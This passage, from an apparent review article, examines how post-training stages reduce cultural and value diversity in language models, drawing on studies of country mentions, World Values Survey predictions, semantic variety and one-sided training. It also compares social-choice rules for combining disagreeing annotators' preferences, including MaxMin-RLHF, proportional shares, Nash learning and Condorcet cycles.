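| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 102 | 151 | 158 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 88 | 151 | 161 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 114 | 145 | 124 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 114 | 121 | 127 |

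In every row, evenness fell most at SFT. OLMo-2-7B mentioned the United States 97 times as a base model and 520 times after SFT. The later stages, which include preference training, changed its evenness by only 0.01.

Evenness alone can exaggerate the narrowing, because a model's score falls when it adds dozens of countries that it rarely mentions. A fairer measure combines evenness with the number of countries. It is the number of equally common countries that would have the same entropy. For OLMo-2-7B, this number falls from about 49 to 24 at SFT and ends at about 26. For OLMo-2-32B, it falls from about 31 to 26 and then rises to 37, so the finished model spreads its mentions more widely across countries than its base model does.

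The favourites also suggest that post-training doesn't simply make models more Western. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, from 148 to 341 on average, while mentions of the United States fell in four. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models more alike wherever they come from. But their counts also show a home-country effect. Mentions of China rose in all three Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba makes, including from 32 to 310 in the smallest. Differences in companies' training data would explain this better than a pull towards one shared average.

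Base and finished models received different prompts, because a base model doesn't reliably answer a bare question. The researchers gave base models four worked examples first, two of which named a country, and threw out any answer that repeated those countries. This left the Olmo 3 base model with no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions. The researchers also gave three finished models the base models' prompt, and those models still favoured Japan, the United States and India, so the format doesn't explain the whole difference. But choosing Japan as an example is weak evidence of a model's values, since a model can describe Japanese family life from an American point of view.

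### The spread of survey answers

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested something closer to values by having models predict real people's answers to the World Values Survey (WVS). Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, and position on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The model then predicted that person's answer to one of six questions, such as how much confidence they had in the government or whether homosexuality is ever justifiable. The test included 10,000 predictions across 12 countries.

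For each question in each country, Ziaei measured dispersion retention, the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of people's answers. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, a base model from Meta, and Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute built from it by SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last row of the table shows results for the DPO version after Ziaei trained it further on survey answers. Distance is how far, on average, the predictions would have to move along the answer scale to match the human distribution, so lower is better.

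| Version | Accuracy | Distance | Retention, all 12 countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50.3% | 0.52 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After SFT | 51.2% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Finished | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO version plus survey training | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

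SFT halved the spread, and preference training restored a little of it. The base model's predictions varied more than people's answers do, so about a third of the drop, from 1.22 to the human level of 1, was a correction. The other two-thirds took the model below the human level. The distance column shows that the base model came closest to the human distribution of all five versions, which suggests that the overshoot did more harm than the correction did good.

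Low retention is not always a fault in this test, however. Each prediction was the model's single most probable answer, and people with the same description often answer differently, so even the best possible predictions would vary less than the respondents' answers. Ziaei estimates that such predictions would retain only about 0.31 of the human spread. The models also predicted poorly. Always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than the base model or any of the three Tulu 3 versions, so much of the base model's extra spread was probably error.

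The gap between groups of countries is harder to dismiss. The ideal guesser would retain about 0.34 in the Western countries and 0.28 in the others. The base model treated both groups alike, but after SFT, retention was 0.81 in one group and 0.43 in the other. The base model may be part of the cause, because a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had almost no gap at any stage that Ziaei tested.

Training on survey answers made the predictions more accurate and less varied. Ziaei used DPO on 100,000 pairs drawn from 15 other WVS questions. In each pair, the preferred answer was the respondent's own, and the rejected one was a different answer someone else had given to the same question. The trained model retained 0.87 of the human spread in Britain but only 0.11 in Nigeria. The ideal guesser would retain 0.31 there, so the model's predictions missed differences between Nigerians that their descriptions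 revealed. Sampling answers from the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, changed only 3.7% of its predictions.

This model predicted that all 1,544 respondents would say a man is "never" justified in beating his wife. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), so the prediction was badly wrong for them. But few people would want a chatbot to give the Kenyan average as its own opinion, and a measure of spread doesn't distinguish between predicting people's answers and stating an opinion.

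Ziaei also tried to teach Qwen 3.5 9B the whole distribution of answers, using reinforcement learning to reward each answer according to how common it was among real respondents in the same country. Accuracy rose from 38% to 48%, while retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21. The reward represented people's views accurately, including the minority's exact share, but training still produced preference collapse because a model earns the most reward by always giving the most common answer.

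### Variety of meaning

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares three ways of training the same base model, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The "Think" version reasons step by step, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. "RL-Zero" applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

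The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and conversations about values. They removed any reasoning before the answer and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured variety as the average distance between the lists for answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

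| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the example answers. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote Think's examples, while Instruct's came from a broader set of sources. But Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Instruct inherited a loss of 62% and regained some of it, ending SFT 38% below the base model. This suggests that varied examples can undo some earlier narrowing, but it doesn't show how they would affect a base model.

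The DPO figures also depend on how much SFT had left to remove. DPO removed 23 of the 62 points remaining in Instruct, which is more than a third, and 4 of the 38 remaining in Think, which is about a tenth. DPO's effect looks small in the Think route partly because SFT had left so little to remove. Comparing stages by their share of the total loss therefore underrates the later ones.

Reinforcement learning preserved more variety than the reweighting formula would suggest. Even without a KL penalty, Think became slightly more varied and RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety. RL-Zero may have kept so much partly because it changed less in every respect. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% of the time for Think and Instruct.

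These figures measure variety of meaning, not variety of values. If 16 replies to the message about a loss each recommended either a counsellor, a journal, a walk or a good night's sleep, they would score as varied even though all of them were secular. If the replies differed only in whether they suggested prayer or counselling, they would score as nearly identical. Karouzos and colleagues likewise say they can detect that a model's answers have narrowed but "cannot determine which perspectives are lost".

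Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because it came from the many different mistakes that base models make. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers excluded these mistakes by measuring variety among correct answers only. On one programming test, less than a tenth of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from eliminating errors. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. Researchers can't make this correction for questions about values, which have no agreed correct answers.

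The loss was especially large on such questions. Think lost 78% of its variety on prompts from PRISM, the dataset of conversations about values. Results were more mixed on a second automated test, which checks whether answers contradict each other. Think's answers to PRISM still tended to contradict one another, while Instruct's did not. Those contradictions might reflect several outlooks or just an inconsistent model, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

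A user could easily miss this kind of narrowing because a model's wording can still vary widely. In the story-writing task, Think used a far wider range of words and phrases than the base model (0.80 against 0.23 on a standard index), but its stories varied less in meaning (0.20 against 0.54). Turning off the step-by-step reasoning restored almost none of the lost variety on any task, so the narrowing comes from what the model learned, not the format of its answers.

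### Training towards one side

Checkpoints from real models can't show what preference training would do by itself, because SFT has nearly always come first. Dierking and colleagues, who proposed a pluralism target as a remedy for collapse, also studied collapse in controlled experiments. They again used CDEval, whose two-sided questions cover Hofstede's six dimensions. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, which reflects attitudes to uncertainty.

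For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model to favour one side and another to favour the opposite side, making 12 runs in all. They kept back about half the questions for testing, including every question about work or family. The starting models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, could mostly take either side when told to, so the researchers could track how training changed that ability.

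The researchers tested each model in three ways. First, they asked a question neutrally to see which side the model took by default. Second, they told the model to answer according to one side and then the other, and counted the question as steerable only if it complied both times. Third, to test recognition, they described a side and asked the model which of the two answers matched it. The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 on questions left out of its training.

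| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Default collapse was complete, and it was still 99% on work and family, even though the model had seen no training questions on those subjects. The model had evidently picked up a general preference for one side. Steerability also almost disappeared, so a one-sided model may fail users who state their outlook as well as those who don't.

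The steerability figure exaggerates the loss, though, because a model that always picks the trained side scores zero even if it retains a good deal of information about the other. When the model instead replied in its own words, without answer options, an AI judge rated how well it followed an instruction to take the untrained side. The score was 6.28 out of 7 before training and 5.12 afterwards, with 4 as neutral. The trained model could still argue, though less firmly, for a view that it would almost never select from a list.

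A model might fail to take the other side because it refuses, or because it can no longer recognize which answer the instruction calls for. Dierking and colleagues found that in most failures the model also could not recognize the right answer. When they trained the collapsed models only to match answers to descriptions, for both sides, steerability rose above its original level, which points to lost recognition as the cause. The models' default mostly stayed where the earlier training had put it.

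Some of this recovery may have occurred because the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts. The default also didn't hold in one of the 12 runs, where the model afterwards took the trained side on only 35% of questions. Still, such a quick recovery would be hard to explain if the first round of training had erased what the model knew about the other side. A developer may be able to keep a firm default and restore most of the lost flexibility afterwards.

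Preference training had similar effects. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the model's default answers collapsed almost completely to one side at every level of optimisation pressure. Steerability stayed above 80% under light pressure (λ = 0.5) but fell below 25% under heavy pressure (λ = 20). Light pressure can therefore produce a model that nearly always takes one side unprompted but readily takes the other when asked.

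With RLHF on Llama 3.1, models took the trained side on 52% of questions at λ = 5, 69% at λ = 20 and more than 85% from λ = 50 upwards. But free-text steerability ended lower at λ = 10 than at λ = 1,000 (4.3 against 5.4 out of 7), and Dierking and colleagues report that it declined with longer training. Each setting had a single run, so chance may explain some of these irregularities.

### A quarter of the labels flipped

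Those runs used unanimous preferences, so they tested one-sided training, not averaging. To simulate majorities of 75% and 55%, the researchers flipped the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the questions before training the reward models. These runs produced the tuned models that took the majority's side on 93% and 70% of questions.

Each question had only one label, and the minority view was represented by flipping the labels on some questions. In real disagreement, several annotators would choose differently on the same question. With only about 240 examples to learn from, the reward models learned a general rule rather than learning the flipped questions as exceptions. Those trained with 25% of labels flipped preferred the majority's side on about 96% of questions they had not seen.

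The minority's only effect was to shrink the difference in score between the two answers. On deference to authority, for example, the typical gap was 0.42 with no labels flipped and 0.23 with a quarter of them flipped. At λ = 1,000, either gap completely determines the outcome.

With 45% of labels flipped, the reward models scored the majority's side higher on roughly two-thirds of unseen questions, and the tuned models took that side on a similar share, 70%. The tuned models therefore probably took whichever side the reward model scored higher on each question, even when the scores were almost equal, rather than giving the minority's answer about a third of the time on every question.

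In the formulas for pooling, a reward model with enough data records a 75–25 split exactly, and only strong optimisation removes the minority view. With limited data, the reward model may extend the majority's view to subjects on which the minority view had prevailed. A developer could then weaken the optimisation by lowering λ and still get a model that leans the majority's way on all those subjects.

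The researchers repeated the SFT experiment with American poll questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Before any new training, Llama 3.1 took the liberal side on 82% of them and could follow both sides on only 46%. One-sided training reduced the second figure to 31%, and recognition training raised it to 66%. The loss was much smaller than on CDEval, but the starting figure was also lower. The model's weak grasp of real groups' opinions before the new training may be more worrying than the loss.

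### Whose ratings, and how to combine them

Simulated majorities don't show how much real people's disagreements matter. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each participant rated five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Participants who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases.

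Some of the disagreement was between social groups. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Ali and colleagues report significant differences between genders, age groups, political camps and ethnic groups, but none between Americans and Germans. Similarly, the five-country survey about chatbot replies found much more disagreement within countries than between them. People within the same group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

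The researchers then fine-tuned seven models with DPO on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. The choice of group had a modest effect, shifting the results by 3 to 5 percentage points. For instance, models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 5.0 points higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

How the ratings were combined had a larger effect. For toxicity, the researchers compared five approaches: keeping every rating, taking the majority vote, using only answers all raters agreed on, taking the first rater's verdict, and averaging. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Using a five-point scale also reduced it about 22% more than using a yes-or-no judgment.

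This result gives critics of averaging some support, since it suggests that settling disagreements before training discards useful information. However, each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating also supplies roughly three times as many judgments, and the larger dataset may account for part of the gain. The test also measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not the range of outlooks a model expresses. The fine-tuned models gave only their most probable answer to each prompt, so the test could not measure variety. Training on every rating also still pools the raters into a single model, which can become less toxic while remaining just as narrow.

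### What averaging still explains

In the models with public checkpoints, most of the measured loss of variety occurs before any preference training. Olmo 3 also loses variety during DPO, but no person compared the answers used in that stage, so the loss is not evidence that averaging human preferences narrows a model.

A defender of the averaging argument can reply that pooled preferences influenced Olmo 3 earlier, through its SFT examples. Other models wrote most of those examples, and their developers may well have tuned them on pooled human judgments. Olmo 3 would then have learned to imitate a narrow style that averaging had produced in those models. None of these five studies can rule this out. A test would need to fine-tune one base model on examples written by people with varied outlooks, then compare preference training with and without pooling.

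Imitating examples does not by itself favour a majority the way optimising for reward does. If 60% of the examples were secular and 40% religious, a perfectly trained model would write both kinds of reply in those proportions. If a model is almost entirely secular after SFT, the most likely reason is that its examples were too. Adding more varied examples addresses that directly, but changing how a reward model combines votes does not.

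The controlled experiments indicate that preference training causes a significant part of the narrowing. DPO and RLHF can both push a model to one side of a value question, and strong pressure can also weaken its ability to take the other side when asked. Instruct lost 23 points at DPO, which shows that this stage can remove a good deal of variety when SFT hasn't already done so. We don't know how much this happens in the leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish checkpoints and may use far more human feedback than the Allen Institute does.

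The order of the stages also limits what a fairer way of combining preferences can achieve. Suppose SFT leaves a model that answers the message about a loss with a secular reply 95% of the time, and 60% of annotators then prefer the religious reply. At λ = 1, the reweighting formula gives a tuned model that still chooses the secular reply 93% of the time. At λ = 10, that share drops to 25%, because stronger optimisation increasingly favours the reply most annotators prefer, and at higher values the secular reply disappears.

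## Combining the preferences of several groups in one model

The order of the stages limits what preference training can restore, but developers still have to decide how that training weighs people who disagree. Suppose 60% of users want a secular reply to the message about a loss and 40% want a religious one. The model can write four kinds of reply, with these values for the two groups:

| Reply | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average | Minimum |
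|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Religious | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Abrupt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A developer could apply any of four rules.

| Rule | What the model writes | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always secular | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Highest minimum | Always balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
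| Pareto optimality | Any reply except the abrupt one | Depends on the reply | Depends on the reply | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Shares in proportion to population | 60% secular, 40% religious | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

A reply is Pareto-optimal if no alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. This criterion excludes only the abrupt reply, which is worse than the balanced one for every group, so the developer must still choose among the rest.

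Choosing the highest minimum here produces a reply that is nobody's favourite, which is what critics of compromise object to. But the rule selects a compromise only when it gives the worse-off group a higher score than the alternatives would. If the balanced reply were worth only 0.45 to each group, the rule would have the model write secular and religious replies equally often, which would give each group 0.5 on average but give each user the wrong kind of reply half the time.

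Proportional shares waste some value here, even though they sound fair. A model that wrote the secular reply 27% of the time and the balanced one 73% of the time would raise the secular group from 0.60 to 0.67 and leave the religious group at 0.40.

### Raising the reward of the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose as an alternative to a single pooled reward, applies the highest-minimum rule. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts a reward model for each, and then follows these steps:

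1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all her recorded choices together.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators now in its group. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the groups settle.
3. Score the assistant's current answers with every group's reward model, and find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the assistant to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

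Suppose one reward model gives an annotator's three choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, while another gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.34 and 0.06, so she joins the first model's group. The last two steps aim to find the model π that maximises

(lowest group average of r_u(x, y)) − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_u is the reward model of group u.

The method doesn't need group labels, but the data must record which choices came from the same person. One comparison per person is not enough for an egalitarian rule, because the data would look the same whether people were indifferent or evenly split. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per person are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

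Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators, half with each of two opposing preferences, and the algorithm had grouped all of them correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the tuned model's answers to 50 prompts with the original model's, judging them separately by each preference. The table gives win rates in percent and lists first the group that was larger in the 10:1 data.

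| Opposed tastes | MaxMin | One reward model, 1:1 data | One reward model, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a schoolchild / for a PhD student | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / thorough | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The large gap between MaxMin and the 10:1 models is misleading, because MaxMin learned from evenly split annotators. The fair comparison is with the 1:1 models, where its advantage is 0.8 to 8 percentage points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points. MaxMin was ahead in all six comparisons, which is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with a real minority. It is also odd that one model could please both people who want friendliness and people who want the opposite, so some of the gain was probably a general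 improvement that suited both.

Maximizing the lowest value any group receives ignores the groups' sizes, so a tiny group with extreme views can have a large influence. Suppose a further 1% of users value a contemptuous reply at 0.5 and every other reply at 0.1, while everyone else values the contemptuous reply at 0. Without a KL penalty, the best model under this rule writes the contemptuous reply 47% of the time, because that gives all three groups the same value, 0.29.

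Noise can have a similar effect. If a few annotators answer at random, the algorithm may put them in their own group, and the assistant will then learn from that group's meaningless rewards whenever they are the lowest. A developer can set a minimum group size, but must then decide how small a minority can be before its views no longer count.

Even identifying the worst-off group is difficult, because a reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group leaves that group's predictions unchanged but can change which group has the lowest average. The published algorithm does not put the groups' scores on a common scale, and comparisons alone do not provide enough information to do so.

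### A test with countries as groups

The annotators in these experiments differed in style, not culture. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, came closer to studying cultural differences by treating countries as groups. In federated training, each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. Each country had a small model that predicted its people's answers to questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys. The server combined the countries' scores in one of four ways and used the result to train a small Gemma model to predict how a typical group would answer.

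One rule used the lowest score for each question, another the average and a third the highest. The fourth, an adaptive rule, gave more weight to countries the model had served badly so far. In the results below, the model had to rank four answer options. A score of 1 means every option was in the right place, and a fairness index of 1 means all countries scored the same.

| Rule | Average score | Score for the worst-served country | Fairness index |
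|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Average score | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

On the ranking score shown here, plain averaging served the worst-off country best, and the rule that maximises the lowest score served it worst, though the differences are small and have no error margins. Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule protects the worst-served country best, but their table does not support this for the ranking score. They give the adaptive rule's worst-country score as 0.61, which is actually its average score.

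The rules differed even less when the model had to predict the percentage choosing each option. When the reward was the distance between the predicted and target percentages, that distance averaged 0.05 under three of the rules and 0.03 under the highest-score rule. One reason is that the adaptive rule switches to plain averaging whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9, and the index was nearly always above that on this measure. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these survey questions may make agreement between groups unusually easy. The scores also measure agreement with each country's prediction model, not with its actual survey answers.

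Grouping people by country can also overlook a minority found in every country. The five-country survey of chatbot replies found much more disagreement within countries than between them. If every country is 60% secular and 40% religious, every country's reward model may prefer the secular reply, and all four rules will then choose it. Protecting the worst-off country would not help the religious minority in each country. MaxMin avoids grouping by country by inferring groups from people's choices, but with only two groups it may separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, with religious and secular people mixed in both.

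### Searching for a set of Pareto-optimal models

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing the number of groups by treating every recorded comparison as a separate goal. A candidate model meets a goal if it ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. The paper proves that, if nobody makes mistakes, the best model for each group is Pareto-optimal on the pooled comparisons. A search for Pareto-optimal candidates can therefore find models that suit each group without group labels.

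The search uses lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing. The algorithm starts with a pool of random candidates, shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in that order. At each comparison, it discards the candidates that fail, unless all of them fail. The survivor goes into the next pool. After many shuffles, the algorithm makes small random changes to the new pool and repeats the process with it.

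If a comparison favouring the secular reply comes first, only candidates that agree with it remain, and a later comparison favouring the religious reply has no effect. Another shuffle may reverse the order, so candidates of both kinds survive across shuffles. But a careless choice that comes first has the same effect as one made from firm conviction, and the proof assumes there are no careless choices.

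Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, robot control and the detection of harmful chatbot answers, but not on cultural groups. The method produces a set of models, so someone still has to pick one or match models to users. Pareto optimality offers little help with that choice. In the example at the start of this section, always giving the secular reply is Pareto-optimal even though it's worth nothing to 40% of users.

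### Shares in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from a near tie between two answers, where RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the majority's choice. If a few people change their minds, the model switches completely to the other answer. They want a model's answers to follow the population's shares instead, and they set four requirements, which voting theorists call axioms:

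- Monotonicity means that an answer's probability can't fall because people rank it higher.
- Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favours it too.
- Population-proportional alignment means that each answer gets at least a fraction α of the share of people who like it best. If α = 1, the shares match exactly.
- Population-bounded manipulability limits how far a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences. The limit depends on the group's size.

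Picking a person at random and giving her favourite answer would meet all four. But pooled comparisons do not show how many people like each answer best. In the two-group example, 60% prefer the secular reply to the balanced one, 60% the balanced to the religious, and 60% the secular to the religious. The same figures can come from a different population, in which 20% like the secular reply best, 40% the balanced reply and 40% the religious reply.

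Comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. Anyone whose favourite is answer i will choose it over every other answer, so the share of such people can't exceed i's worst result:

u(i) = lowest value, over all other answers j, of P(i preferred to j)

Kim and colleagues then give each reply a probability in proportion to its limit, π(i) = u(i) / (sum of all the limits). In the example, the limits are 0.6 for the secular reply, 0.4 each for the balanced and religious replies, and 0 for the abrupt one. The model therefore writes secular replies three-sevenths of the time (43%), and balanced and religious replies two-sevenths of the time each (29%). The balanced reply gets a share although it is nobody's favourite, because the data are consistent with 40% of people liking it best.

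The limits add up to 1.4, which guarantees an α of at least 1/1.4, or 71%. A developer can calculate this figure from the data without knowing the true shares. With only two answers, the shares are exact. With many answers, the guarantee can be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that with M answers, no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α of more than 2/M for every population.

Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule. An answer that beats every other answer in a majority vote is a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. A model that always gives the Condorcet winner leaves no share for anyone else's favourite, so no method can both do that and be proportional. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point in between, with

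π(i) proportional to u(i) × exp(k × u(i))

At k = 0, the shares are the same as above. At k = 10, the secular reply's share rises to 85%, and it approaches 100% as k grows further.

They first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, measuring how often people preferred the recommended film to one picked at random. RLHF scored 78% and Nash learning, a method explained below, scored 77%, but both had an α of 0, so some people's favourite film was never recommended. The proportional method scored 60%, with an α of 0.49.

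The results for language models were mixed. When the team trained a small Qwen model on simulated preferences between ten colours, α was 0.09, compared with 0.00 for DPO, but the win rate over the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On ordinary prompts with simulated differences in style, α was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO, and the win rates were nearly equal. With differences in expertise, α was 0.14, compared with 0.13. GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences on ordinary prompts and classified the answers, which Kim and colleagues say made the measurements noisy.

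The method uses only first choices, which don't show whether the 40% who preferred the losing reply find the winning one acceptable or offensive. A proportional model also doesn't match replies to users, so a religious user of a perfectly proportional model would get a secular reply 60% of the time.

### When majorities form a cycle

With three groups, majority preferences may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose people rank three replies to the message about a loss as follows:

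| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Secular | Balanced | Religious |
| 35% | Balanced | Religious | Secular |
| 25% | Religious | Secular | Balanced |

People in the last group would rather read a plainly secular reply than a balanced one that mixes prayer with counselling. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, in which 65% prefer the secular reply to the balanced one, 75% prefer the balanced reply to the religious one, and 60% prefer the religious reply to the secular one.

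Majorities prefer the secular reply to the balanced one, the balanced reply to the religious one, and the religious reply to the secular one. A single score for each reply cannot represent all three preferences, because they form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally on all pairs would rank the balanced reply first because it has the highest Borda count, even though 65% of people prefer the secular reply to it.

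Nash learning from human feedback avoids scores. A model learns to predict how often people prefer one answer to another, and two copies of the assistant then compete to write the preferred answer. Training looks for the model π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

maximise over π the lowest value, over all π′, of P(answer from π preferred to answer from π′)

In the example, each reply loses to one of the others, so the solution is a mixture of 50% secular, 20% balanced and 30% religious replies. Whichever reply an opponent gives, people prefer it to one drawn from this mixture exactly half the time. The proportions differ from the sizes of the groups, which are 40%, 35% and 25%. Each reply's share depends on the margin of the vote between the other two, so the religious reply gets more than its supporters' share and the balanced reply gets less.

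Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, when there are no ties and no KL penalty, Nash learning settles on a single answer if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Nash learning therefore does not protect minorities in general. With two answers and a 51–49 split, it gives the majority's answer every time. A cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, does not guarantee a mixture either, because a fourth answer might beat all three.

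How often cycles occur depends on the assumptions. With three answers, Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of all possible ways of dividing people among the six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that, for any fixed number of three or more annotators who rank the answers independently, the chance of having no cycle falls exponentially as answers are added, so a cycle is almost certain when there are many answers. This holds both when every ranking is equally likely and under the Luce model, in which some answers are more popular than others.

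The theorem doesn't support the paper's broad conclusion that reward models will fail to represent human preferences. In the Luce model, if answer A has popularity a and answer B has popularity b, a random person ranks A above B with probability a / (a + b). That is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model with enough data could reproduce the whole population's preferences perfectly. The cycles come from chance majorities on a small panel of annotators. The paper's definition of failure is also strict, because a cycle among three clumsy paraphrases counts as much as a cycle among answers that express three different outlooks.

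Cultural disagreement could cause cycles that persist in the whole population, as the three-group example shows, but it doesn't always. Voting theorists have shown that majorities cannot form a cycle if everyone places the answers along the same line, such as from secular to religious, and prefers those closer to their own position. The cycle in the example depends on the 25% who like the middle option least. Liu and colleagues note that cycles occur in real votes but do not measure how common they are in preferences for chatbot replies.

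### Using voting theory to choose a rule

If different rules lead to different models, developers need reasons for choosing one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, can supply them. In their main example, 23 voters rank three options:

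| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

For the same votes, the choice of rule decides the winner. Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here resolves a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, elects B.

Voting theory can't identify one correct rule for combining preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails. Most theorists respond by dropping the condition that the group's choice between two options must not depend on how people rank a third.

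Conitzer and colleagues therefore ask developers to make the rule explicit. They propose that a jury, rather than one annotator, rank the answers to a prompt, and that developers use a rule chosen in advance to combine the rankings before training the reward model on the result. Alternatively, a developer could train a model to predict individuals' ratings from their characteristics, simulate a representative sample of the public, and combine the simulated ratings. That would correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators, but someone must decide which characteristics to include, and the simulated members of a group may be stereotypes.

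The theory also helps predict how people might manipulate a rule. Suppose three people rate a reply 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, and the developer uses the average, 5. The first person can lower it to 4, closer to her own view, by reporting 0. If the developer uses the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0.

Another useful test is independence of clones, which requires that adding a near-copy of one answer not change whether a different answer wins. Borda count fails this test, and near-copies are common when a language model writes the answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy that reduces an answer's weight as the number of similar answers grows. The result depends on how the developer measures similarity, and a measure based mostly on wording might treat a secular and a religious condolence as copies.

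*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies two axioms to linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank one answer above another if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some possible reward function agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned ranking matches it.

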